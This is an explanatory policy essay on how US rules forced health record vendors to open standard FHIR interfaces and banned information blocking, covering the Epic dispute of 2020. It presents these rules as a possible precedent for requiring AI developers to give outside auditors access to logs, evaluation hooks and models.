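# Health record interoperability rules as a precedent for auditor access to AI systems

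## How health records became closed systems, and why the government stepped in

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital or medical practice keeps its patients' records. Between 2009 and 2026 the United States government paid hospitals and doctors to buy this software, set up tests for it, and later required its makers to open it so that a patient's data could pass to another hospital, to the patient, or to a program from another company. Two systems are interoperable when each can use what the other sends without special effort on either side. The interoperability rules are a long and well-documented attempt to make private software companies give outsiders access. This makes them relevant to outsiders who now want to examine companies' artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

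### Who buys the software and who cannot leave it

Clinicians use an EHR to write notes, order drugs and tests, read laboratory and radiology results, and check for allergies and drug interactions. Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues (2026), in *A problem of Epic proportion*, call it "the operational spine of modern healthcare". The hospital or practice chooses the product and pays the vendor, and the patient has no part in the purchase.

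Abulibdeh and colleagues estimate that leaving Epic Systems, the biggest American vendor, costs a large hospital group from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $1 billion. That covers licences, consultants, redesigning daily work and converting old data. Staff also get less done while they learn the new system. Economists call these switching costs. A customer who cannot afford them is locked in, even when a better product is on sale.

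The market has also become more concentrated. Epic's share of acute care hospital beds rose from 20.6% in 2012 to 46.5% in 2018, and to 54.9% in 2024. Epic's defenders reply that hospitals choose it freely after long evaluations, that any complex business software is costly to replace, and that a single integrated product saves a hospital from having to connect several. Much of that is true, but it doesn't resolve the problem of lock-in, because a hospital can be content with its vendor and still have no practical way to leave.

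A vendor that benefits from lock-in has a reason to restrict data, because customers who can move their records easily can also leave or add a rival's product alongside the vendor's own. The fullest early account of these incentives is the *Report on Health Information Blocking* (2015) from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that writes the rules for health record software. ONC received about 60 unsolicited complaints in 2014, most of them against vendors.

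Customers told ONC about fees each time a user sent, received or searched for a record, high prices for connecting to a local laboratory, and charges for exporting their own data. Some said their vendor forbade them to connect other companies' products, even those that had passed the federal tests. Others complained that vendors did not publish an application programming interface (API), which is a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. ONC thought differences in vendors' costs explained some of the variation in prices, but not all of it, and suspected that some vendors set prices to deter connections with competitors.

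One of ONC's hypothetical scenarios, drawn from the complaints, shows how a vendor might refuse a connection to hold back a competitor. A national laboratory chain also sells EHR software, which a small medical practice uses to order tests. The area's largest health insurer then makes the chain's main competitor its preferred laboratory. The practice offers to pay the full cost of a connection to the competitor, but the chain refuses, although it routinely builds such connections to other laboratories. The practice can no longer order tests electronically for most of its patients, and it loses a federal payment that depended on doing so. ONC could find no privacy, safety or reliability reason for the refusal, only a wish to steer laboratory business.

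In another scenario, a vendor in a billing dispute uses a hidden "kill switch" to encrypt every patient record on the customer's computers. The vendor then refuses to give the customer even 48 hours of access to copy the records.

More competition between vendors would not necessarily fix this. *The relationship between hospital and EHR vendor market dynamics* argues that vendors competing for the same customers have more reason to lock them in, and so less reason to support exchange. A later ONC survey found some support for this argument, since organisations in regions with more vendor competition reported more obstruction. Hospitals also have reasons to withhold records. Doing so makes it harder for patients to take their business elsewhere, and a hospital paid for each service can lose income when shared records make a repeat test unnecessary.

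### The HITECH Act and what the money bought

The federal government helped create the market it later had to open. In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of that year's economic recovery law. The Act authorised payments through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, and Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs both, offered each eligible clinician up to $44,000 over five years through Medicare or up to $63,750 over six years through Medicaid. Hospitals could receive far more.

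The payments came with a condition that the law called "meaningful use", which required a hospital to use certified software for a list of federally defined purposes, not just own it. *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs* explains that a hospital normally qualified by attestation, meaning it reported that it had met the criteria. A second route, open mainly to hospitals with at least 10% Medicaid patients, paid them for adopting or upgrading a system before they had met the criteria. Exchange between institutions became prominent only in the second stage of the programme. According to *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies*, a core objective of that stage was to send a clinical summary when a patient moved from one provider to another.

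Medicare and Medicaid spent more under the Act than forecast. The Congressional Budget Office expected them to spend $32.7 billion between 2009 and 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*). By August 2018, Medicare had paid $24.8 billion, including $15.2 billion to hospitals, and Medicaid had paid $13.1 billion (CMS, 2018), for a total of about $37.9 billion.

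Hospitals responded. The best series comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association, which ONC analysed in a brief that now stands under a later name of the office, as ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016). It tracks two measures, which are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Earliest figure | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a "basic" EHR in use, with clinicians' notes, in one or more units of the hospital | 9.4% (2008) | 83.8% |
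| Possession of a certified EHR, meaning the right to use one | 71.9% (2011) | 96.0% |

Some hospitals would have bought the software without the incentive payments, so the payments explain only part of the rise. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) compares hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that were not. The yearly adoption rate rose from 3.2% before the incentives to 14.2% after among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1% to 3.3% among ineligible ones. If the ineligible group shows what would have happened without payments, the programme added roughly eight percentage points a year. This estimate is not exact because the two groups differ in other ways, but low adoption among psychiatric hospitals, which were also ineligible, suggests that the payments mattered. ASTP found that only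 15% of psychiatric hospitals had a basic system in 2015.

The money moved records from paper into software faster than it got organisations to exchange them. By early 2015 a little over six in ten hospitals had sent or received patient information electronically outside their own organisation. ONC found that products could meet every certification requirement and still work together poorly, because the underlying standards left vendors so much room to differ. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that the Act's deadlines favoured vendors who already had staff and experience, and that Congress did nothing to guard against market concentration.

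### How a voluntary certificate binds

Certification was ONC's main way to influence vendors, although no law obliges them to apply for it. ONC launched its certification programme in 2010 and describes it as voluntary. Outside laboratories test products against ONC's criteria, and certification bodies authorised by ONC issue the certificates and are supposed to check later that the products still conform.

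The government puts pressure on the hospitals that buy EHR software. HITECH's bonuses gave way to penalties in 2015, and the penalties remain. Under CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide for Eligible Hospitals* (2026), a hospital must enter a 15-character number showing that its EHR is certified, report on its use of the software over at least 180 days, score at least 80 points, and attest that it has not knowingly restricted the software's ability to work with other systems. This programme is the old incentive scheme, which CMS (2026) dates to 2011. It was given its present name in 2018.

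A hospital that fails loses three quarters of the annual increase in its Medicare inpatient rates for one year. CMS (2025) set that increase at 2.6% for fiscal 2026, so a hospital that receives $100 million a year at those rates would lose about two percentage points, or $2 million. For critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, failing reduces what Medicare pays from 101% of their reasonable costs to 100%.

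Few hospitals will buy a product that costs them this much, so vendors who want to sell to them need the certificate. This arrangement let the government shape a whole industry's products without ordering any company to do anything, but it also made the certificate hard to take away. In December 2014 Congress urged ONC to decertify products that blocked the sharing of data. ONC answered that this would punish the vendor's customers, who would lose Medicare money or have to buy a new system, and called the remedy "a blunt instrument". Decertification was also legally difficult because the certification bodies judged whether a product met technical criteria, while most complaints concerned the vendor's prices, contracts and refusals.

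### From the 2015 report to the Cures Act

Congress had also asked how many vendors and hospitals were blocking information. ONC could not answer because it had no power to make hospitals produce their contracts and little power over vendors outside the certification programme. Customers told its staff that confidentiality clauses stopped them from discussing terms, and the staff had seen contracts that forbade customers from giving any opinion on how the software performed. The Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, had warned in 2012 that such clauses put patients at risk because they discouraged people from talking about faults.

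ONC defined information blocking as knowing and unreasonable interference with the exchange or use of electronic health information. It was sure that such blocking occurred, but most of it, "even in egregious cases", broke no law. ONC told Congress that new legislation would probably be necessary.

Surveys soon measured how widespread the complaints were. Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer (2017) questioned leaders of health information exchanges, the organisations that carry records between providers. Of the 60 who replied, half said that vendors routinely blocked information and a quarter said the same of hospitals. A later survey, reported in ONC's *Information Blocking Through the Eyes of Health Information Exchanges*, found that 55% of exchanges saw vendors block information at least sometimes, and that 82% sometimes or often met prices they thought unreasonable. These figures reflect the perceptions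 of respondents who depend on connections for their living, and who had not heard the vendors' side or applied a legal test. But the respondents were well placed to see what happened, and their answers agree with the complaints about the source of the problem.

Congress acted before either survey appeared. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 banned information blocking, subject to exceptions that the health department would write, and gave the department's Inspector General (OIG) power to investigate. The Act also led to a rule requiring certified vendors to provide a standard API built on the Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) data standard. ONC's information-blocking regulations did not take effect until 5 April 2021, six years after its report and more than four years after the Act.

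### The same question about AI

An auditor of an AI system is anyone outside the developer who examines it, whether a regulator, a government institute, a contracted firm or an independent researcher. The auditor may want to know what the system did in a particular incident, how it behaves under test, or what inside it produces that behaviour. Developers have what auditors need to answer these questions, and they mostly decide how much to give, to whom and on what terms. Like an EHR vendor, a developer may have good reasons to refuse, such as security or user privacy, and may also have something to lose from what an outsider finds.

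Would it help to oblige developers to build a standard means of access and keep it open, as the United States obliged EHR vendors to do? Such a mandated interface could serve three kinds of access, and the health record has a partial counterpart for each:

- **Logs.** A log is a time-stamped record of what a system and its users did. Auditors need it to reconstruct events. EHR software keeps logs of who opened or changed a patient's record.
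- **Evaluation hooks.** An evaluation hook is a standard connection point through which an outside party can run tests on an AI system and read the results. The nearest thing in health is the certification test.
- **Access to the model.** Black-box access covers inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the full model, including its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine what the model does. The health counterpart is the API through which other programs reach patient records.

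The last of these comparisons is the loosest, because white-box access gives an auditor the AI developer's product itself. A hospital that asks its vendor for data wants its own patients' records, which the vendor can hand over without revealing how its software works.

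## The standard interface that record vendors had to build

The Cures Act required vendors to publish APIs through which others could access health information "without special effort". That phrase is too vague to build or test against, so ONC turned it into two regulations. The first, 45 CFR 170.315(g)(10), known in the field as (g)(10), is a certification criterion that sets out what the interface must do. The second, section 170.404, covers the vendor's conduct, including its documentation, prices and treatment of rivals.

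### A standard before a mandate

Work on FHIR began in 2011, before the mandate, at Health Level Seven (HL7), a non-profit that writes standards for health data. HL7 published a first draft for comment in 2012 and a trial version in September 2014, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a proposed rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HL7's earlier standards moved whole messages or documents between systems. FHIR splits a record into small units called resources, such as Patient, Observation or MedicationRequest, which a program can fetch with ordinary web requests. HL7 wanted web developers to be able to use tools they already knew.

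In 2015 ONC required certified products to have an API for the first time, but it named no standard, so a vendor could pass by showing that its interface returned the right data in its own format. Vendors and hospitals then agreed on a common format through a voluntary collaboration called the Argonaut Project. Its guide narrowed FHIR's many options to a set that suited American records. Vendors deployed it widely, and developers used it to build the first apps that could collect a patient's records from many hospitals. HHS cites Apple's health records feature for the iPhone, announced in January 2018, as an example.

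ONC published the binding rule on 1 May 2020. It required certified products to support a newer version of FHIR and three guides on data, login and bulk export. Vendors originally had until 2 May 2022 to deliver the new interface to customers, but ONC extended the deadline to 31 December 2022 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The mandate therefore took effect ten years after the first draft, and it covered a kind of interface that many hospitals were already running. HHS partly credits its loose 2015 requirement, which it says "helped catalyze the industry" to agree on a guide. That is probably a little generous, since the Argonaut Project started in December 2014, before ONC had finished the 2015 rule. Still, ONC first required an interface of some kind, the industry settled on a format, and ONC then made a version of that format compulsory.

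### What the interface has to provide

The required content is listed in the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), which includes allergies, medicines, laboratory results, clinical notes and basic facts about the patient. ONC issues a new version each year, and the regulation specifies which version vendors must support. The 2020 rule used version 1, and version 3 became mandatory at the start of 2026.

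The list is narrower than the Act's wording, "all data elements of a patient's electronic health record". ONC's *API Conditions and Maintenance of Certification at § 170.404* interprets that phrase, for the API rules, as the data that (g)(10) requires. The ban on information blocking covers more data, but a vendor does not have to send the rest through the standard interface.

The list can also shrink. In March 2025 ONC announced that it would not enforce the requirements on sexual orientation and gender identity, and in June it published version 3.1 without those items. A government that controls the list can change what outsiders see without changing the rest of the interface.

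USCDI lists the data, and the US Core Implementation Guide specifies its format. The guide's profile for each kind of FHIR resource marks some elements as mandatory and others as "must support". FHIR allows the value of an Observation to take any of eleven forms, such as a quantity with a unit, a whole number or text. A vendor must support at least one of these forms and publicly document which ones it supports. It may not convert a number to text when sending the data. ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* adds that vendors must provide clinical notes as plain text, because converting them to PDF would make them harder for other programs to use.

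Apps get permission to see the data through the process in the SMART App Launch guide, which builds on OAuth 2.0, the method that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. SMART covers apps that a patient opens on a phone and apps that a clinician opens from inside the EHR. In both cases, (g)(10) requires vendors to let the app read records, but they don't have to let it add to or change them.

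### One laboratory result, from registration to answer

Suppose a patient with diabetes wants a phone app to show the results of a haemoglobin A1c blood test, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. The app gets them as follows.

1. The app's developer registers the app with the authorisation server, the part of the vendor's system that controls access. The server issues an identifier and, if the app can store one safely, a secret that works like a password.
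2. The patient opens the app and picks the hospital. The app looks up the hospital's address in a directory that the vendor publishes, then asks the server there what it supports and where to send a login request.
3. The app sends the patient to a login page that belongs to the hospital or its vendor, with a list of the permissions it wants. Here it wants to read laboratory results. The patient logs in and approves or refuses, and the app never receives the password.
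4. If the patient approves, the server returns a short-lived code. The app sends this code back with its secret and receives two tokens, which are strings of characters that prove it has permission. The access token opens the data now, and the refresh token lets the app obtain new access tokens later.
5. The app sends its request with the access token attached: `GET fhir/Observation?patient=123&category=laboratory&code=4548-4`. The last number identifies the A1c test in LOINC, a public catalogue of laboratory tests. The vendor Elation Health publishes request formats of this kind for each type of data in its product.
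6. The server checks that the token covers this patient's laboratory results and returns the matching records as structured text.

Much simplified, one of those records looks like this:

```
resourceType:       Observation
status:             final
category:           laboratory
code:               4548-4 (Hemoglobin A1c)
subject:            Patient/123
effectiveDateTime:  2026-11-03
valueQuantity:      6.9 %
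```

Any app that supports US Core can read this answer, whichever vendor's server sent it. The app can plot the value next to results from a hospital that uses a different vendor, and neither vendor has to do any work for that particular app.

Access tokens soon expire, but the patient does not have to log in again each time, because (g)(10) requires the refresh token to last at least three months if the app can keep it safe. For apps that hold a secret, each use renews the token for at least three more months. Patients can refuse this lasting access at the start or limit an app to one kind of data, such as immunisations. If a patient withdraws permission, the server must cut the app off within an hour, a requirement that ONC's *HTI-1 Overview Fact Sheet* (2023) lists among that year's changes. Hospitals may demand more frequent logins for security, but ONC warns that doing so too often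 could count as information blocking.

Bulk export lets a hospital's research department, or an insurer with the hospital's agreement, obtain data on thousands of patients at once. The organization's program registers in advance and obtains its own token, so nobody has to log in. It then requests data on a group of patients, such as everyone with a certain disease or everyone in one insurance plan. Preparing the files takes time, so the server first returns an address where the program can check progress, and later a list of links to the finished files. ONC did not require certified products to import such files, because the industry was still developing standards for doing so.

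### How a laboratory tests it

Vendors show that they meet all this with Inferno, an open-source testing program. ONC's *Health IT Feedback and Inquiry Portal* has a separate section for questions about the Inferno test kit for (g)(10). The kit stands in for an app. It logs in, obtains tokens, requests each kind of data, and compares the responses with the US Core profiles. A vendor can run the same tests itself before a laboratory does, and a critic with access to a server can run them too.

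An open test of this kind settles many arguments about whether a product conforms, but it also lets vendors know exactly what to prepare for. Vendors have built software to pass a known test, as the later case of eClinicalWorks illustrates. A pass shows that a product can answer correctly when it holds suitable test data, but not that every hospital's installation does.

Corrections to the standard reach products slowly. After ONC approves a correction to the bulk export guide, vendors have 90 days before it counts in testing and 18 months before inspectors fault a product already on the market for lacking it. ONC applied one such correction to tests from October 2021 and to products in use from January 2023.

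### Rules on fees, rivals and delay

A vendor could build a technically perfect interface and still keep outsiders away with high prices, secret terms or slow paperwork. Section 170.404 is meant to prevent this, and it addresses the complaints ONC collected in 2014 fairly directly. An AI developer could keep auditors away in the same ways.

Customers had complained that vendors did not publish their APIs. Vendors must now post complete technical and business documentation at a public link that anyone can open without registering or signing anything. The documentation must include every fee, restriction and registration requirement. It must describe fees in plain language and give the calculation method where the amount varies.

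The rule on prices starts from a prohibition, since any fee that the regulation does not expressly permit is illegal. It permits three:

| What the fee is for | Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, installing and upgrading the API | The hospital or practice | Reasonable costs, with a reasonable profit |
| Traffic, when the vendor hosts the API | The hospital or practice | The added cost of that traffic |
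| Optional extras, such as promotion in an app store | The app's developer | Reasonable profit allowed, but the developer must be able to do without the extra |

A developer pays nothing to connect. ONC forbids charges for documentation, access to the test environments a developer needs, and the addresses of hospitals' servers. A vendor also may not pass on the cost of modernising its old databases as an API cost. ONC reasons that such costs come from the vendor's own past decisions to build its product in non-standard ways. Vendors must keep detailed records of their fees and the costs behind them so that an inspector can check them.

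Section 170.404 binds vendors, not hospitals, so hospitals can still charge for some things. HHS partly addressed this gap in November 2026, when it issued a final version of its privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on the privacy of health records. The rule makes transfers to a patient's personal health app free and gives providers 15 days to meet requests for access (Pennic 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*).

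A vendor must offer its API to competitors and everyone else on terms no worse than those it gives itself and its partners. The terms may not depend on whether the other party competes with the vendor or how much money that party stands to make. In return for access, the vendor may not demand a promise not to compete, an exclusive deal, a transfer of intellectual property, or access to the other company's data. It also may not require apps to pass its own test, which would be an easy way to reject competitors.

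The hospital, not its vendor, decides who may connect, and patients largely decide for their own data. ONC holds that when a patient chooses an app, there is generally no need for anyone to vet its security, and that such vetting would be interference. This position removes a common excuse for delay, but it is the most contestable part of the scheme because it leaves patients to judge for themselves whether an app will protect their records.

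A vendor may check that a developer is who it claims to be, but must finish within ten business days and switch the app on within five more. Once the app is running, the vendor must make reasonable efforts not to break it and must normally give notice before changing the interface or the terms.

Finally, apps need to know where to connect. Since 31 December 2024, vendors have had to publish, free and in FHIR format, the address of every customer's server for patient access, along with the customer's name, location and an official identifier. They must review the list every quarter. ONC considered a similar list for bulk export but left it out after some commenters raised concerns, such as the need for the hospital's consent.

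### Where a certified interface can still fall short

An interface can pass under these rules without being easy to use, for several reasons, most of which are visible in ONC's own guidance.

The first difficulty is registration, because vendors have to demonstrate a registration process but don't have to follow any standard for it. A developer who wants to reach hospitals using twenty different vendors may have to learn twenty procedures. Vendors also differ in how they give long-lasting tokens to phone apps, because the SMART guide is ambiguous about this and ONC lets each vendor choose.

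The data also vary. Two vendors can support different forms of the same element and both conform. Older records and records from other systems don't have to use the standard codes. In the example above, an A1c result from 2009 might be stored under a local code, and a search for 4548-4 would miss it. ONC encourages vendors to translate such records but does not require it.

According to ONC's guidance, the information blocking rules do not require hospitals and other providers to install software certified to (g)(10), although the Medicare rules on certified EHRs pressure them to do so. The vendor's deadlines do not bind a hospital that runs its own review of apps. If that review is slow or unfair, the remedy is an information blocking complaint, and deciding one is much harder than checking whether a server returned the right data.

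ONC acknowledges some of this variation but expects the shared standards to make the interfaces work together anyway. Two further parts of the programme were supposed to show whether they do.

### Real-world testing and Insights

Congress anticipated that a product that passed laboratory tests might not perform as well in a hospital, so the Cures Act requires vendors to test their certified products in the settings where customers use them. ONC had each vendor publish a plan for this "real-world testing" every year and report the results afterwards. Vendors designed and ran the tests themselves, which cost the government less but gave outsiders less reason to trust the tests.

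In June 2025 ONC stopped enforcing part of this duty, and in December HHS proposed to write the reduction into the regulation. According to the law firm Reed Smith, under the proposal vendors would no longer submit plans and would give full results only for (g)(10) and three newer API criteria. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that the final rule of October 2026 ended the annual plans and limited the reporting of results to the core API criteria and the interfaces that providers use to request insurers' approval for treatment. The interface that matters most to outsiders is therefore still tested, but vendors no longer have to publish a plan that commits them to what they will measure. This makes it harder to notice when a vendor drops an unflattering measure.

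The other part, Insights, was meant to show how much people use certified software. The Cures Act called for a reporting programme, and ONC put it into a rule in December 2023. One measure was the number of individual patients who obtained their records through the (g)(10) interface. ONC (2023) set a slow timetable. Vendors would collect the first data during 2026 and report it in July 2027, and further measures would follow in 2028 and 2029.

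ONC cut the programme back before it had produced any reports. On 29 April 2025, ONC announced that it would enforce only one measure, on the use of FHIR in apps, and HHS later proposed to remove most of the others from the regulation. According to ONC's *Use of FHIR in apps through certified health IT* (2023), the remaining measure records the volume and type of FHIR resources that pass to apps, relative to the number of active installations. This will help to show whether installed interfaces are used at all. It is a poor substitute for a count of patients, because one app that refreshes its data every hour can generate more traffic than thousands of people who each check their records once.

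Vendors had to deliver the interface by the end of 2022, but the first Insights reports on its use were not due until four and a half years later. By then HHS had already rewritten the certification programme around FHIR. The reports could have shown which interfaces people used and which went unused, but they came too late to inform that decision.

### The October 2026 rule

The rewriting came in HTI-5, the fifth in a series of rules called Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability. HHS published the final rule on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect on 28 December and some parts on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

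In December 2025 HHS proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, revise seven and leave 19 unchanged. The final rule removes 14, revises seven and keeps 39 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The requirements it drops include the "model cards" that described predictive AI tools inside health records.

HHS had argued that many criteria no longer served a purpose because vendors had shown the same functions repeatedly in tests, in some cases for more than a decade. The department did not expect them to remove a function just because certification stopped requiring it. But it kept all 13 criteria on privacy and security, which it had proposed to remove. Gayed reports that hospitals and practices had feared that vendors would drop those features to save money, leaving buyers to check for themselves. Small and rural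 providers worried most, since they have the least power to demand such features in a contract.

HHS and the providers disagree about what happens to a mandated feature once the mandate ends. HHS has the stronger case for functions that customers use every day and would notice losing. The providers' argument is better for features that a buyer can't easily inspect. It may also apply to an interface that mainly serves outsiders, because the customer who pays for the software isn't the one who suffers when the interface works badly.

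HHS estimated savings of $1.53 billion from the proposed rule and $1.55 billion from the final rule, although the final rule removes fewer than half as many criteria. The number of criteria is evidently a poor predictor of what a certification programme costs.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, welcomed the result and HHS's decision to put off its proposed changes to the information blocking rules. Those changes would have narrowed some of the exceptions that let vendors and hospitals refuse access. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) also reports the delay.

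The (g)(10) criterion remained the centre of the programme after the cuts. HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the cuts as preparation for "a new foundation on which to build FHIR-based API requirements". The department wants future interfaces to support more than reading data, carry more kinds of data and perform better under automated use. It also expects developers to combine FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to external data sources.

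## Epic and the fight over the information blocking rule

The certification rules govern how one standard interface must work. The ban on information blocking is broader and covers a vendor's refusals, prices, contracts and delays involving nearly all the patient data it controls. Epic campaigned against the ban in early 2020, shortly before ONC finalized it. The dispute has since shifted to the exceptions, which set out when a vendor may lawfully refuse a request or attach conditions to it.

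### What counts as information blocking

HIMSS, a professional society for health technology, reproduces the current definition in its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Information blocking is a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires the practice or an exception covers it. Whether a practice counts also depends on what the vendor or hospital knew.

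The ban applies to three groups, which the regulation calls actors: developers of certified health IT, health information networks and exchanges, and healthcare providers. A vendor with one certified product is also covered for its other products. A vendor with none is not covered unless it also runs a network. A vendor could avoid the ban by giving up its certifications, but few hospitals would then buy from it. Anyone, including a competitor, can make a request.

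Electronic health information (EHI) is, roughly, the electronic part of the records that HIPAA entitles a patient to see. It includes medical and billing records and any others a provider uses to make decisions about the patient, but not psychotherapy notes or material compiled for a lawsuit.

Under the "likely to interfere" test, an investigator does not have to show that anyone failed to get the data. A high fee, a contract term or a slow approval process can be enough if it would probably discourage people from seeking the data. A practice is not automatically illegal when no exception covers it, and HHS maintains that investigators must examine each case on its own facts.

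The rule sets a stricter test of knowledge for vendors and networks than for providers. Vendors and networks break it if they know, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere. A provider breaks it only if it actually knows both that the practice is likely to interfere and that it is unreasonable. Suppose a vendor and a hospital each make every new app wait three months for a security review. The vendor can't defend itself by saying it never considered the effect, because a competent software company would have. The hospital has a defence if its managers sincerely believed that three months was a sensible precaution. This makes cases against hospitals hard to prove, and it may give vendors a reason to let their customers refuse access instead of doing so themselves.

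### The ten exceptions

An actor that meets every condition of an exception can be certain that its practice is not information blocking. ONC's 2019 proposal contained seven exceptions, and 45 CFR Part 171 now contains ten.

| Exception | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Withholding data to reduce a risk of harm to a patient or someone else |
| Privacy | Withholding data until the legal conditions for release exist, or because the patient asked |
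| Security | Restricting access to protect data against a specific risk |
| Infeasibility | Refusing a request that the actor cannot meet, or cannot reasonably meet |
| Health IT performance | Taking a system offline for maintenance or improvement |
| Protecting care access | Withholding data that could expose someone to legal action over lawful reproductive health care |
| Manner | Supplying data by a different technical route from the one requested |
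| Fees | Charging for access, with a reasonable profit |
| Licensing | Requiring a licence for technology that others need to reach the data |
| TEFCA manner | Supplying data only through TEFCA, a national exchange framework, if both sides belong to it |

ASTP/ONC's *HTI-3 Final Rule* added the most recent exception, for reproductive care, in December 2024 and also revised the privacy and infeasibility exceptions. Six of the ten exceptions are particularly useful to a vendor that wants to refuse a connection.

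The privacy exception mainly lets an actor obey other privacy laws. If a state requires written consent before a clinic releases certain records, the clinic may wait for the consent, but it must apply the same practice to everyone. If a patient sends a defective form, the clinic must make reasonable efforts to give the patient a valid one. A general fear that an app will misuse the data does not qualify for the exception.

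To qualify for the security exception, the vendor must restrict access only as far as a specific security risk requires and apply the restriction without discrimination. It also needs either a written security policy based on a risk assessment or a case-specific finding that no less obstructive measure would work. These conditions are sensible, but outsiders can rarely check whether the vendor has met them, because only the vendor knows its own weaknesses and it has good reason not to disclose them.

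A vendor that relies on infeasibility must meet one of five conditions and explain its reasons in writing within ten business days. Two fairly uncontroversial conditions cover events outside the vendor's control, such as a natural disaster, and data that it cannot separate from other data it must not release. The third, "infeasible under the circumstances", depends on the cost of the request relative to the vendor's resources and on whether the vendor gives the same access to its own businesses or partners. The vendor may not consider whether access would help a competitor. ONC added the remaining two conditions in December 2023, and they became the main subject of the later dispute.

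Under the manner exception, the vendor must use the route the requester prefers unless it is technically unable to or the two sides can't agree on terms. If they agree, no limit on fees or licence terms applies. Otherwise, the vendor may offer certified technology, another published standard, or a machine-readable file instead, but its fees must then satisfy the fees exception and its licences must satisfy the licensing exception.

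Under the fees exception, a vendor must base its charges on its costs and apply the same objective criteria to all similar customers. It may not charge a customer more for being a competitor, and it may not charge patients for electronic access to their own data. The licensing exception gives the vendor ten business days to open negotiations and thirty to offer a licence. It requires reasonable royalties and bans exclusivity and non-compete promises, as the API rules do.

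A vendor therefore has a strong incentive to steer a valuable connection towards a private agreement, where it can charge what the other side will pay. The requester is protected only if it can fall back on a regulated alternative that is good enough to build a product on.

### The campaign of early 2020

ONC proposed the rule in 2019 and was close to finalizing it by January 2020. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Epic CEO Faulkner Tamps Down Lawsuit Talk in Regulatory Conflict With Feds*, CNBC reported on 22 January that Judy Faulkner, Epic's chief executive, had emailed the heads of some of the largest American hospital systems. She asked them to sign a joint letter opposing the rule. In the email, she warned that costs would rise, care would suffer, and patients and their relatives would lose control of confidential information (Dworetzky, 2020, *Epic backing off Google, urging hospital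 customers to oppose HHS data-sharing rules*). She added that Epic fully supported patients' access to their records.

About 60 health systems signed a letter to the health secretary, Alex Azar, according to KFF Health News' *About 60 Hospitals Join Epic In Fight Against HHS Rules* (2020). The letter called the rule a heavy burden on hospitals and a danger to privacy. The signatories were Epic's customers, and few could afford to leave it. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of what hospitals in general thought, even if the signatories' concerns were sincere.

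Politico reported that Epic might join a lawsuit if HHS went ahead with the rule, according to Digital Health's *Faulkner squares up for Epic interoperability fight* (2020). Faulkner soon played down the idea, and Epic did not sue.

Epic's best argument was about privacy. HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not most apps that patients choose for themselves. The company behind such an app might sell the records it receives, which often contain facts about patients' relatives, who never agreed to share them. Epic told the trade publication HealthLeaders that app companies should come under privacy rules similar to HIPAA before ONC finished its own rule. ONC had no power to write such rules for apps, and nobody knew when Congress would, so Epic was in effect asking for an open-ended delay.

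Others made the intellectual property argument more forcefully than Faulkner did in her email. Tommy Thompson, a former health secretary and governor of Wisconsin, where Epic has its headquarters, argued in a newspaper article that the rule would force Epic to give trade secrets to technology companies for little or no payment. The proposed licensing exception required vendors to deal with competitors on reasonable terms, but it let them charge royalties.

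Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft supported the rule, according to a CNBC article on the website of the Wisconsin Technology Council. All three stood to gain from easier access to records. Cerner, then Epic's main competitor, also backed it, as did patient advocates. Marc Probst, chief information officer of the hospital group Intermountain, told HealthLeaders that he disagreed with Epic's underlying premise and wanted more openness. Jonathan Bush, a health technology executive, accused Epic of protecting its business from new competitors and dismissed the privacy argument as condescending to patients (Becker's Hospital Review's *Jonathan Bush*). Bush also had a business interest in the debate, having recently joined the board of Innovaccer, a health data company.

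Azar answered in a speech at a health policy conference on 11 February. *HHS Stands Behind Final Rules on Interoperability of Patient Data* (Inserro, 2020) reports that he accused opponents of defending an outdated status quo and said that "scare tactics" would not stop the reforms. Don Rucker, who then led ONC, was asked whether the privacy concerns were real. He called privacy a huge issue, but added that most people love the convenience of their smartphones. That was a weak reply, because people can enjoy an app without knowing where it sends their data.

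### What the final rule conceded

ONC released the final rule in March 2020 with its main structure intact. It gave ground on scope, technical routes and timing.

ONC narrowed the definition of EHI to records within HIPAA's right of access. The proposed definition was broader and could have included information about prices. ONC also limited the ban at first to the data in version 1 of USCDI. According to HHS, this limit was due to end in May 2022. Because of the pandemic, ONC then delayed the start of the ban from November 2020 to April 2021 and extended the limit to October 2022. The ban did not cover all EHI until then, almost six years after Congress passed the Cures Act.

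ONC also created the manner exception, which had not been in the proposal, in response to comments about the breadth of EHI and the need for flexibility in how actors supply data. It wanted companies to remain free to negotiate market terms. Many others had submitted similar comments in 2019, so these changes can't be attributed to Epic's letter alone.

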